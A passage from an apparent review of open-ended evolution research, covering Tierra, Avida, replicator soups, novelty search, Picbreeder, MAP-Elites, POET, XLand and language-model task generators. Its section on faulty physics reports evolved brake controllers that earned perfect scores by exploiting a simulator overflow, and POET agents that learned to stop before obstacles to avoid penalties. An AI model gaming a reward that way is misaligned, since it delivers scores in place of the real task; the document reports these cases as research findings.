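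Parasites usually appear within the first few million instructions, and a single flipped bit can produce one. The ancestor's copy procedure starts with the template 1100. One flip turns this into 1110, the template that marks the end of the organism. The mutant therefore measures its length as 45 and gives its child only the first 45 instructions, which do not include the copy procedure. When the child calls that procedure, its processor searches nearby memory, finds the copy procedure of an intact neighbour and runs it. Organisms with other survival strategies evolved later.

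| Organism | Length | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Runs its own copy procedure |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbour's copy procedure |
| Resistant host | 79 | Runs its own, and the 45-instruction parasite dies out around it |
| Second parasite | 51 | Gets past the resistance |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Captures a parasite's processor |
| Social organism | 61 | Reproduces only next to others like itself |
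| Cheat | 27 | Sits between social organisms and captures the control they pass along |

When a parasite calls a hyper-parasite's copy procedure, the hyper-parasite keeps control and loads its own position and length into the parasite's processor, which from then on makes copies of the hyper-parasite. Ray had not programmed any of these relationships. Evolution also made copying more efficient. The ancestor needed 839 steps to make its first copy, while Ray later described a 22-instruction program that copied itself in 146 steps without a host.

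Less happened in long runs. Ray ran some for up to 2.86 billion executed instructions without favouring short programs. Programs about 80 instructions long dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Over the next one or two million, programs of 400 to 800 instructions replaced them, and no community later settled at a much larger size. Two communities died out soon after their typical program length moved to between 700 and 1,400 instructions, probably because long programs accumulated too many copying errors.

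Programs of new lengths kept appearing, with 1,180 lengths in a run of 2.56 billion instructions, but most of that is what Taylor would call exploratory novelty. Taylor later concluded that digital organisms in general soon reach a nearly stable state, which fits the long runs better than Ray's description of his results as open-ended evolution.

### Avida and the value of stepping stones

Avida, a later system, also uses self-copying programs and jumps by template, but its organisms can earn extra processor time by doing calculations. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used it to find out whether selection could produce a function that needs many instructions working together. (Lenski also started the long experiment with *E. coli*.)

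The logic function EQU compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. The organisms' only logic instruction, nand, outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise outputs 1. EQU requires at least five nand instructions, and the shortest program that Lenski and colleagues could write for it had 19 instructions in total. The ancestral organism, 50 instructions long, could copy itself but could not perform any logic function. They started each population with 3,600 copies of this ancestor on a grid, where each newborn replaced a neighbour or its own parent, and let it run for about 16,000 times as long as the ancestor took to reproduce.

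In the main experiment, organisms also earned rewards for eight simpler functions. The easiest doubled an organism's speed, harder ones multiplied it by 4, 8 or 16, and EQU multiplied it by 32.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
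| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The difference between 46% and 34% could be due to chance, but the result of zero could not. The populations in that group had smaller genomes and bred faster, so they tested 76% more genotypes on average than the populations with all the rewards. They therefore did not fail for lack of attempts.

The simpler functions served as stepping stones to EQU. In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, EQU depended on 35 instructions, and 22 of these were also necessary for simpler functions. No particular simpler function was essential, since each was missing from the parent of at least one of the 23 organisms that first performed EQU.

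Of the 111 genetic changes that led to EQU in that population, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The second-to-last change destroyed a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half, and the next one produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. In three of the 23 populations, EQU relied on a mutation that had been harmful one step earlier. A program with a strict fitness function, which would keep only improvements, would have missed those paths.

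This experiment supports Valiant's idea that selection builds complex functions in stages, each useful by itself, but the researchers chose the stages. Each rewarded function multiplies an organism's running speed, so an organism that performs all nine runs about 34 million times as fast as one of the same length that performs none. No tenth function is rewarded. Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" and replied that Darwin's theory requires useful intermediates. That answers a doubt about biological evolution, but open-ended evolution needs a supply of new stages that nobody has specified in advance.

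### Simulated bodies and faulty physics

In *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), Karl Sims evolved creatures with bodies made of rigid blocks connected by joints, in a simulated physical world. Each creature's genome is a network of instructions that describes both the blocks and the artificial neurons that move them. An instruction can refer back to itself, so one mutation can add a row of identical limbs. Sims scored the creatures on how fast they swam or walked, how high they jumped, or how well they followed a light. He typically kept the best fifth of a population of 300 and ran up to about 100 generations. The creatures evolved paddles, snake-like bodies and several ways of crawling that he had not planned.

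Speed over the ground is a fixed goal, so these runs were searches like the ten-bit one, but with a far richer set of candidates. In a second paper that year, Sims had creatures compete for control of a cube placed between them. Some evolved arms to cover the cube, while others pushed the opponent away. A creature's score now depended on what its rivals had evolved, which brings the method a little closer to natural selection, although the contest never changed.

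Selection favours whatever the simulation rewards, even when the reward results from a mistake. Sims warned that evolving creatures would exploit any error that gave them free energy. He also let each body collapse before the test began, so that tall creatures could not score well by falling over.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator error that the engineer Robert Feldt documented in the 1990s. Feldt was evolving programs to control the brakes that stop an aircraft as it lands. The simulator gave better scores for smaller forces on the aircraft. Some programs braked so violently that the force was too large for the computer to store, and the simulator recorded it as zero. These programs got perfect scores for landings that would have destroyed the aircraft.

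Errors of this kind are another drawback of richer environments. Simulating more physics allows a wider range of adaptations to evolve, but it also introduces more errors that organisms can exploit. Once a population survives by exploiting an error, there is little selection pressure for it to evolve anything else.

### Replicators from random programs

Ray and the Avida researchers wrote their first organisms by hand. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts that the computer scientist John Koza found self-copying programs in the language Lisp by random search and then evolved them further. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues asked whether replicators would arise if programs simply ran and overwrote each other.

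Agüera y Arcas and colleagues simulated a soup of 131,072 strings, each made of 64 random bytes. The strings run as programs in BFF, a language with ten instructions, and most byte values do nothing. In every round, or epoch, the system pairs the strings at random, joins each pair end to end and runs the result as one program, which can rewrite itself as it runs. The system then separates the two halves and returns them to the soup. There is no fitness function and no built-in copying, so a string spreads only if its own instructions copy it over its partner. To detect when copies had taken over, the researchers compressed the soup, because a soup full of copies compresses to a much smaller file than a random one.

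Replicators took over in about 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. They also took over when the researchers switched off random mutation. To test whether lucky initial strings explained the takeovers, the researchers ran many soups briefly and compared them with soups in which they had planted a working replicator. Takeovers were much rarer without the planted replicator. The researchers concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs interact and modify themselves. However, none arose in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, although the researchers could write one by hand.

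In July 2026, members of the same Google team challenged this conclusion (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026). In *BFF*, they had built a detector that recognises a single replicator, so they no longer had to wait for replicators to take over the soup. They compared the normal soup with a process that just generates random strings and tests each one.

| How new strings arise | Average number tested before the first replicator |
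|---|---|
| Programs interact in pairs | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, but treating the value 64 as an instruction | 94,000 |

With the best choice of bytes, random sampling needs about one-fiftieth as many tests as interaction. The value 64 helps because it equals the length of a string, so it can set the reading and writing positions to the same point in the two halves. Copying then starts correctly aligned.

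The comparison is less one-sided than it looks from the last row, because a person who understood the language chose those bytes. Knierim and colleagues also tried a slower random process that changed about one byte in a hundred per step, which is close to the rate of change under interaction. It took 440 million tests with all byte values equally likely and 990,000 with the best choice of bytes. Interaction therefore does much better than mutation with equally likely bytes and somewhat worse than mutation with well-chosen ones.

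Replicators can also appear without spreading. Five million tests correspond to 2.5 million interactions, or fewer than 40 epochs in a soup of the original size, yet 60% of the original runs had no takeover after 16,000 epochs. The comparison is rough because the two papers used slightly different dialects of BFF, but it suggests that most early replicators die out. When Knierim and colleagues limited how far the soup could join previously copied pieces to build strings, replicators still appeared but no longer took over. So replicators need interaction to spread, but the first one is short enough to find by luck.

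Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reported more complex dynamics after replicators took over the soup. In a version that used the instructions of the Z80, a 1970s microprocessor, replicators that copied a whole block with a single instruction replaced those that copied themselves two bytes at a time. Like Tierra's shorter replicators, the new ones were better at copying themselves, and nothing in the soup rewarded a program for doing anything else.

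In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added such a reward. They divided 524,288 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes each among 32 grids and assigned each grid a polynomial, such as a quadratic or a cubic, for its programs to calculate. A program that gave the right answer for three test inputs had a 100% chance of being allowed to interact, minus a small penalty for running time, while one that failed had a 30% chance. A solution could spread only if the same 32 bytes also contained working instructions for copying.

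Self-replication and calculation both evolved from random bytes. The first replicators used the whole program for copying, and the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. Later replicators used a block-copy instruction, which needs only a few bytes and leaves room for calculation. Once they took over, the number of solved tasks rose. Rewarding calculation sped up this takeover. When Cicala and colleagues removed the block-copy instruction from the language, programs evolved a loop that copies one byte at a time. In runs without tasks, the switch to this loop was still incomplete after ten million epochs.

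### Why the simulations stall

In *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution*, Taylor argues that a system will evolve in an open-ended way if it has five things:

- individuals robust enough to survive until they reproduce;
- a medium that allows a practically unlimited variety of organisms and interactions;
- organisms that can produce offspring more complex than themselves;
- mutations that often lead from one viable organism to another;
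- something that keeps driving the population to change.

He supports the list with examples from biology and from earlier simulations. If an experiment removes one item and evolution suffers, that is evidence that the item is necessary. His claim that all five together are sufficient is much harder to test, because nobody knows how to confirm that a medium allows unlimited variety. *What's holding artificial life back from open-ended evolution?*, by Dolson, Vostinar and Ofria, presents measures of the barriers to open-endedness that are intended to let researchers test such explanations more rigorously. Several experiments have changed one suspected cause at a time.

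Channon (2019) enlarged Geb, his simulated world of neural-network agents, to test whether its small size was limiting the complexity that evolved. When he increased only the size of the world, or only the number of neurons an agent could have, the complexity of the most complex agent approached a limit. When he increased both, complexity kept rising, but only logarithmically. If doubling both adds one unit of complexity, adding ten units requires making both about a thousand times as large.

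A larger world can raise the limit on what evolves, but only if it gives the population varied tasks. Size alone did not help in the soup of polynomial tasks. Cicala and colleagues gave all 524,288 programs a single task, so each task had 32 times as many programs as in the divided version. These populations solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all among the simplest, and did much worse than the divided population. The Avida populations rewarded only for EQU also failed to evolve it, despite testing more genotypes.

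**An environment that is too simple.** The Avida experiment also tests this explanation, because changing only the rewards raised the number of populations that evolved EQU from 0 to 23 out of 50. Cicala and colleagues produced a similar effect by letting programs move between tasks. With no contact between grids, programs solved nothing harder than first-order polynomials. When 5% of interactions used a partner drawn from the whole population, solutions to easy tasks could spread and be used to build solutions to harder ones. Performance fell again at 50%. Giving partial credit for nearly correct answers did not help, with or without contact between grids.

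Cicala and colleagues traced which grids had supplied programs to which others, then trained whole populations on one task at a time. Populations that followed a sequence based on this family tree did markedly better on quadratics and cubics than those that followed a sequence ordered by difficulty, so the useful stepping stones were not simply the easier tasks. The original population had found a good order by itself, though from a list of 32 tasks that people had written.

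Taylor thinks calculation is too narrow a source of variety. Some of the most important events in natural evolution produced new senses and new ways of acting on the world, which let organisms use parts of the environment that earlier ones could not. In Tierra and Avida, the designer decides what an organism can sense and do. The idea that a world with richer physics would keep evolution going is still conjecture, and Feldt's brakes show one reason such a world is hard to build.

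Parasites could exist in Tierra because organisms could run each other's code. To test how much this mattered, Ray started a community with hosts of 20 different lengths and switched off mutation. After 30 million instructions, only eight lengths were left. When he added one type of parasite to the same starting community, 16 lengths remained after 35 million instructions, counting the parasite. Interaction therefore preserved variety, but because mutation was off, the test could not show whether interaction also creates it.

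Taylor points out that the same design also limits how organisms can interact. In Core War, an older game in which programs fight for memory, any program could overwrite any other, so evolution could not last long. Tierra and Avida protect each organism's memory, which allows prolonged evolution but leaves the organisms relatively isolated from one another.

Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley built a simulated world called Chromaria to test what keeps creating new opportunities for organisms. Their 2014 paper, *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, proposed four conditions: organisms must meet some non-trivial requirement before they can reproduce; new organisms must create new ways of meeting it; organisms must decide for themselves how and where to interact with the world; and their size and complexity must have no built-in limit.

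Chromaria's creatures have coloured bodies and neural networks that steer them across a flat surface. A creature can reproduce only if it settles in a place whose colours suit its own. Its body then becomes part of the landscape, so later creatures can settle on it, including some that had nowhere to settle before. Soros and Stanley tested the first two conditions by removing them. In one version, creatures could reproduce wherever they settled, and in another, settled creatures no longer created places for others. Neither version sustained the variety of the full world. The other two conditions remained hypotheses. The result may also depend on details of Chromaria, where colour is almost the only means by which a creature can create opportunities for others.

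**Fragile encodings.** An encoding is the way a genome specifies an organism. In a fragile encoding, most mutations are fatal. The encoding affects how evolution starts. Replicators arise in BFF but have not arisen in SUBLEQ. In Knierim and colleagues' tests, a better mixture of bytes shortened the search for the first replicator by a factor of 300.

Evidence about later evolution is more mixed. Cicala and colleagues mutated three kinds of replicator and found that those using the block-copy instruction survived most often, while the original kind, which copied two bytes at a time, survived least often. Selection had moved the population towards the sturdier kind even without tasks. A population can therefore partly repair a fragile encoding if the language contains a sturdier alternative. Tierra's language had no such alternative for its long genomes. At 1,000 instructions, copying alone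 causes between 0.4 and 1 error per child, enough to explain why two communities died soon after their programs reached about that length. But Ray did not rerun them with a lower mutation rate to check. Nobody has shown that a better encoding would turn a stalled system into an open-ended one.

In Tierra, the organisms can change their copying code but not the simulated processor that interprets it. Taylor considers this a limitation, because in nature the organisation of the genome, the mutation rate and the means of passing on genes have all evolved.

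Cicala and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea. They replaced evolved copying with a built-in operation that overwrote the partner with an exact copy, and left the tasks and the contact between grids unchanged. Programs with built-in copying solved more of the harder tasks, because all 32 bytes were free for calculation and copying never failed. Programs that had to evolve their own copying reached the same solutions by more varied routes at every mutation rate tested. Built-in copying was therefore an advantage for solving a fixed list of problems, but Taylor is concerned with much longer periods, over which a population might benefit from new ways of inheriting and combining genes. A 32-byte program has very little room to evolve these.

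## Experiments that reward novelty or generate new tasks

The Avida populations evolved EQU only when the researchers also rewarded simpler functions. For a more ambitious goal, nobody may know which intermediate forms to reward. In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, Lehman and Stanley (2008) proposed dropping the goal and rewarding any candidate that behaves unlike earlier ones, so that intermediate forms survive because they are new. Later systems also generate new problems for the candidates to solve. Neither approach requires a world of competing organisms like Tierra, but both need a source of variety, and in most of these systems people supply much of it.

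### Novelty search

Novelty search is an ordinary evolutionary algorithm with a different score. The researcher first chooses a behaviour description, a list of numbers that records what a candidate did in its test, such as where a robot stopped. The program then repeats four steps:

1. It tests each candidate and records its behaviour.
2. It finds the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier candidates.
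3. It scores the candidate by its average distance from those k neighbours.
4. It breeds from the highest scorers, and adds any candidate whose score passes a threshold to the archive.

The novelty of a behaviour x is therefore

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

where the sum runs over the k nearest neighbours, μ₁ to μₖ, and dist is whatever measure of difference suits the problem.

Suppose that earlier robots stopped at the points (2, 2), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (9, 1), that k is 2, and that dist is the square of the straight-line distance. A robot that stops at (3, 3) has its two nearest neighbours at a squared distance of 1, so its novelty is 1. A robot that stops at (7, 3) has its two nearest neighbours at squared distances of 8 and 17, so its novelty is 12.5 and it is much more likely to reproduce. The goal's position doesn't affect either score. The archive discourages the population from returning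 to places it has already left to earn the same reward again.

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) tested the method on simulated robots in two mazes. A small neural network steered each robot, using six distance sensors and a sense of the goal's direction. Both mazes had dead ends that led towards the goal, and in the harder one a robot had to pass through areas much further from the goal before reaching it. Some runs rewarded robots for stopping close to the goal, others rewarded novel stopping points, and the rest selected parents at random. All runs used NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm that starts with small networks and adds neurons and connections by mutation. Each run could test up to 250,000 robots.

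| What the runs rewarded | Medium maze: runs solved (of 40) | Hard maze: runs solved (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Novel stopping points | 40 | 39 |
| Stopping close to the goal | 40 | 3 |
| Nothing (random selection) | 21 | 4 |

Novelty search needed about 18,000 tests on average to solve the medium maze, and the objective-based search needed about 56,000. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than choosing parents at random, because it kept the population in dead ends. Lehman and Stanley designed the mazes so that moving closer to the goal could lead into a dead end. In a maze without dead ends, distance from the goal would have been a good guide. They also report that novelty search produced two-legged simulated robots that walked farther than those evolved for distance, so the advantage is not limited to mazes.

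Novelty search worked in the hard maze partly because outer walls enclosed it. After robots had stopped in all the easily reached places, the only new places were further along the corridors, and reaching them required better steering. The walls therefore helped direct the search toward the goal. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, a robot could count as novel just by wandering into the empty space outside in a slightly different direction from the others. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and objective-based search in 2 of 100, which is not a significant difference.

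### Deciding what counts as different

The behaviour description also helped the search reach the goal. It recorded where a robot stopped, and a robot could stop at the goal, so a search that covered the whole floor had to reach it. If the description had recorded how often each robot turned left, the program could have kept finding new behaviours without any robot leaving the first corridor.

Lehman and Stanley tried several other ways of describing a robot's behavior in the enclosed hard maze. Recording its position at 200 moments, which gives 400 numbers, made no significant difference. Novelty search still solved the maze consistently when they recorded only which quarter of it the robot stopped in. But when they recorded only the robot's final distance from the goal, it solved the maze in just 11 of 40 runs. That description treats all points equally far from the goal as the same, so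 a robot in a dead end can keep a useful position on the other side of the maze from counting as novel. The length of the description mattered less than whether it distinguished stepping stones from dead ends.

Other researchers have had more trouble with large behaviour spaces. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) cites three earlier studies that found novelty search can perform poorly when the space is vast or includes features unrelated to the task. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) compared a behaviour description with two features, both directly related to the task, with one that had four. The longer description led to fewer good solutions because the search explored combinations that did not help. On another task in the paper, though, novelty search did well despite a larger space.

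Distance also becomes less informative as the number of measurements grows. *BR-NS* (2021) points out that for many distributions of points, the nearest and furthest neighbours become almost equally far away. If each measurement is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the distance between two random points typically varies by about half its average with two measurements, but by only 3% with 400. Nearly every behaviour then looks equally novel. The maze robots may have avoided this problem because each robot's successive positions were close together, so its 400 numbers were far from independent.

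Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations* adds a fitness objective to the novelty score, which pulls the search back towards the task.
- *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) has the program learn a behaviour space, so that nobody has to design one from prior knowledge.
- *BR-NS* does without both the archive and the nearest-neighbour distance.
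- *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) brings in a person to help select candidates, because novelty search tends to get lost in unrestricted domains.

None of these shows which differences are worth pursuing without an outside standard. *Agent Spaces* (2021) explains why such a standard is hard to avoid. A researcher can compare two behaviour descriptions by which one leads to more diverse behaviour, but measuring that diversity requires a behaviour description. The researcher can instead compare them by which one finds better agents, but this brings back the objectives that novelty search was meant to abandon.

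### Picbreeder

People can often recognise a promising form without being able to say what makes it promising. Picbreeder, a website that opened in August 2007, relied on this ability. A visitor saw a set of images, selected the ones they liked, and received a new set of mutated copies. Visitors could publish an image they were satisfied with, and anyone else could then continue evolving it, which the site called branching. A small network drew each image by calculating the brightness of each point from its position and its distance from the centre. NEAT evolved these networks, so later images could be more complex than early ones.

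People who breed images by hand usually tire after 10 to 20 generations, a problem that branching solved. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) report in *Picbreeder* that by August 2010 the site had more than 7,500 published images from over 155,000 selections, and that 88% of the images had branched from another one. An average session lasted about 20 generations, but an average image had about 151 generations behind it. Users had evolved recognisable faces, animals, cars and landscapes.

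Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tried to evolve six of these images again. They kept Picbreeder's networks and mutation methods but replaced the human visitor with a fitness function that rewarded resemblance to the target image. They ran 20 searches for each image, each lasting up to 30,000 generations, with 150 candidates per generation instead of Picbreeder's 15.

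| Target image | Generations on Picbreeder | Automated runs that reached it (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

The Skull took 74 generations to evolve, so users had to look at roughly 1,100 images to produce it. An automated run could test 4.5 million images without finding it. The Skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and a program that rewards resemblance to a skull would discard them. Woolley and Stanley argue that comparing images more accurately would make this problem worse, because it would penalise these ancestors more heavily.

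This experiment supports the conclusion that resemblance is a bad guide to a distant target when random mutation supplies the candidates. It does not show that people are better than a program at reaching a chosen image, because Woolley and Stanley picked the targets after users had found them. Nobody had set out to breed the Skull, and finding one of many interesting images is much easier than finding a particular one. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that users who arrive with a specific image in mind are often frustrated, and that evolving the Skull again from scratch by hand is virtually impossible.

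Other methods can do better with the same targets. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) notes that searching for many different good solutions helps, and that gradient learning works well on a network whose structure is fixed in advance. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) examines the separate question of whether a trained network's internal representation of an image is as neat as an evolved one's.

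Picbreeder's users supplied judgement that is missing from a behaviour description. They already knew what faces and animals look like, so they could notice a vague likeness and develop it. They could also change goals, as in an example from *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* in which a user evolving an egg sees it turn into something like a teapot and decides to pursue the teapot instead.

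Popularity was a weaker guide. Highly rated images were more likely than others to have highly rated descendants, but most highly rated images came from parents that were not highly rated, so it was important to keep unpopular images too. Secretan and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.088) between an image's rating and the number of generations behind it. The system depended on a few enthusiasts, with ten users responsible for more than half of the highly rated images. Mutation provided the variation, but without these people there would have been little reason to keep one image rather than another.

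### MAP-Elites and the use of archives

Picbreeder kept every published image as a possible starting point. MAP-Elites, which *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced, automates a similar idea. The researcher chooses a few features of the solutions and divides the range of each into intervals, which makes a grid. Each cell of the grid stores the best solution found so far with that combination of features, called its elite. *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017) sets out the loop, which starts from a few initial solutions:

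1. Pick a stored solution at random and make a changed copy.
2. Measure the copy's features to find which cell it belongs in.
3. Measure its performance.
4. Store it if the cell is empty or if it performs better than the current elite, and otherwise discard it.

For example, suppose a researcher wants a six-legged robot to walk fast and describes each way of walking by how much of the time each leg touches the ground. With five levels for each leg, the grid has 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. A slow robot that hops on three legs competes only with others that use their legs in the same way, so it survives even if robots in other cells walk ten times as fast. If one of its descendants uses a fourth leg, that descendant moves to another cell and may replace the elite there. A program that kept only the fastest walkers would have discarded the hopping robot before it could produce that descendant.

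The finished archive is useful because a damaged robot can search it for a way of walking that still works, but the method needs many tests. Elites that behave very differently often have similar genomes, and Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, use this similarity to try to reduce the number of tests.

Like novelty search, MAP-Elites needs a description of behaviour, but it also needs a measure of performance. The grid sets a firm limit on variety, because once the robot's 15,625 cells are full, the program can only improve the solutions in them. In Taylor's terms this is exploratory novelty, since the program cannot add a new feature to the grid.

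### POET

An archive preserves different solutions to a problem that stays the same. POET (the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer) also changes the problem. Wang, Lehman and colleagues introduced it in 2019 with a simulated two-legged walker that has to cross obstacle courses. A few numbers specify each course: the height of the stumps, the width of the gaps, the height and number of the steps, and the roughness of the ground. POET starts with one easy, flat course and pairs it with one untrained agent, a neural network that controls the walker. It then repeats these steps:

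1. It trains each agent on its own course with evolution strategies.
2. At intervals, it mutates courses whose agents are doing well enough, to produce new courses.
3. It rejects new courses that are too easy or too hard for the agents it already has. This test is called the minimal criterion. Among the courses that pass, it prefers those least like earlier ones.
4. It tests agents on one another's courses. If an agent from elsewhere does better than the resident, a copy replaces the resident. This is called transfer.
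5. When there are too many active courses, it retires the oldest.

The minimal criterion keeps difficulty close to what agents can learn next. Without it, most random changes to a course would make it either trivial or too hard for any agent to start to solve. Transfer lets an agent benefit from training on a different problem. In one case, an agent on flat ground had learned to move forward while dragging a knee and was stuck with this crouching gait. A copy moved to a course with stumps, where it had to learn to stand upright. The upright walker was then transferred back to the flat course and became better there than the original agent.

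Wang and colleagues took hard courses that POET had created and solved, and tested whether evolution strategies could solve each one from scratch. The agents failed, often because they had learned to stop in front of an obstacle to avoid the penalty for falling. The researchers then tried a curriculum that started with flat ground and moved each obstacle setting step by step towards the target. This worked for some of the milder courses but not for the hardest. POET could solve the hardest courses because its agents had taken indirect routes through other courses.

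The comparison has the same weakness as the one with the Skull, because POET could abandon any course that its agents failed to master, while direct training had to solve particular courses chosen from POET's successes. A fairer test would also give POET hard courses that someone else had chosen. The results still support the narrower claim that letting an agent move between courses can train it better than steadily raising the difficulty of a single course.

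The original POET can only combine a few kinds of obstacle. In 2020, Wang, Lehman and colleagues replaced these in *Enhanced POET* with a network that calculates the height of the ground at each point, like the networks that drew Picbreeder's images. Evolution can enlarge this network, so the landscapes can become more intricate without a fixed limit. They also changed the test for whether a course is new. The program ranks all its agents by how well they do on each course, and two courses count as different if the rankings differ. This test doesn't require describing a course by its gaps and stumps, and it ignores differences that don't affect which agents do well.

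Wang and colleagues measured progress by counting the new courses that POET created and solved. A course counted only if it was neither too easy nor too hard when tested against all the agents produced so far, and if an agent later solved it. The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds of the loop, while Enhanced POET's was still rising when the runs ended at 60,000.

A better way of encoding the environment therefore kept the process going at least three times as long. But all these courses are still uneven ground for one walker with a fixed body. They have no objects to pick up, no doors and no other walkers. The program can make the ground more complicated forever without giving an agent a reason to use a tool. Clune, one of POET's designers, treats POET as an early step towards his AI-generating algorithms, which would need a much wider range of environments.

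### Training in generated worlds

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, applied the same idea to a much larger set of tasks. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes XLand, a program that generates three-dimensional worlds and games for one or more players. Each game combines simple conditions, such as holding a purple cube or standing where an opponent cannot see the player. The last generation of agents trained on about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. As in POET, a filter rejected tasks that were too easy or too hard for the current agent, and the filter's settings evolved along with the population of agents.

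Agents in XLand learned mostly through gradients, while selection adjusted the training process and copied successful agents. The final agents earned some reward in every test game that a person could solve, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that they had not seen in training. XLand is therefore good evidence that a changing supply of tasks produces broad abilities, but it shows little about what mutation and selection can do without gradients.

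AdA, which DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team presented in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), trained in an extended version of XLand. Some tasks now had hidden rules, for example that two objects turn into a third when they touch. The agent had a memory and several attempts at each task, so it could test combinations and use the results in later attempts, with no change to its parameters. The training program again favoured tasks at the edge of the agent's ability.

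All of this variety came from a generator that people had written. It could produce billions of tasks by combining a short list of objects, conditions and rules, but it could not add a new kind of rule to the list. This may help explain why AdA's novelty levelled off, as Hughes and colleagues reported, even though the agent had encountered only a small fraction of the possible tasks.

### Models that write tasks and judge what is interesting

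A programming language can describe far more than XLand's list of rules. But most programs would make useless environments, so a search through them needs some way to tell which are worth trying. OMNI-EPIC, by Faldor, Zhang and colleagues (2024), gives this job to language models. (Here the models write the problems, unlike in systems where they rewrite candidate solutions.) It works as follows:

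1. The program retrieves earlier tasks from an archive, including some that the agent failed.
2. A language model reads them and proposes a new task in words, which should be learnable and interesting.
3. A model turns the description into code for a simulated world, with a reward and a test for success.
4. A model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it is not interestingly different.
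5. An agent trains on the task with gradient learning, and the result goes into the archive.

The models draw on what people have written about games, sports, buildings and everyday life, so OMNI-EPIC can propose a task with moving platforms and then one about clearing a table. To show how far this variety could extend, Faldor and colleagues ran the system for 200 tasks without training any agents, assuming that each task could be solved. That run is evidence of the range of tasks the models can write, but their shorter experiments, in which agents had to learn the tasks, are better evidence about the whole loop. Training is the slow part, so a system can generate tasks much faster than it can test whether they lead to further progress.

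ASAL, from Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), uses a trained model to evaluate artificial worlds rather than tasks. The model turns each picture of a simulation into a list of numbers, with similar lists for pictures with similar content. One of ASAL's methods searches for worlds in which each new picture's list is as far as possible from the closest earlier one. This distance is the novelty score with k = 1, applied to the history of a single world, in a behaviour space the model learned from existing images.

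Kumar and colleagues scored all 262,144 rules in a family that includes Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which cells switch on and off according to their neighbours. Some rules scored higher than Conway's. A high score means that the pictures a rule produces keep changing in ways that a model trained on images can detect. The patterns do not have to reproduce or adapt to score highly, and the model may overlook a change that is important in the simulation but looks minor compared with the images it learned from.

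*Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* uses hand-picked measures rather than a trained model. Flow-Lenia is a version of Lenia in which the amount of matter stays constant. Each piece of matter carries some of the rules for its own behaviour, so several kinds of pattern can live and compete in one world. The search describes each world by seven numbers: its evolutionary activity, the size of a compressed video of the run, and how evenly its matter is spread at five scales. It picks a random target for these numbers, finds the earlier world that came closest, and runs it again with slightly changed settings.

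The researchers divided each of the seven measures into five intervals to count how much of the space the search had covered. The curiosity-driven search reached 576 combinations of intervals, and random settings reached 205. There are 5⁷ = 78,125 combinations, so the curiosity-driven search covered less than 1% of them, although many of the rest may be impossible because the measures are related. The researchers saw patterns that resembled colonies, feeding and the formation of separate species, but these are interpretations of videos.

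They then reran 40 varied worlds at different sizes and durations, for a total of 1,680 simulations. At the largest size, some worlds formed structures bigger than an entire small world. But evolutionary activity rose quickly at first and then much more slowly, and the small worlds seemed to settle within 10,000 to 40,000 steps. Worlds with 36 times the area ended with only about four times as many distinct sets of local rules. Most of the continuing variety in this project therefore comes from the outer search, which keeps starting new worlds with different laws. They have not yet shown that any single world can keep producing new forms by itself.

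### Picbreeder without people

A trained model that has learned enough about human interests might be able to replace Picbreeder's users. Earle and colleagues tested this in 2026 with models that interpret text and images. The models could do nearly everything that visitors to the site could: browse the published images, branch from one, select parents, change the strength of mutation, rate images and publish new ones. They were given no target. When the models could choose when to publish, they did so almost immediately, so the researchers made each session last 20 generations.

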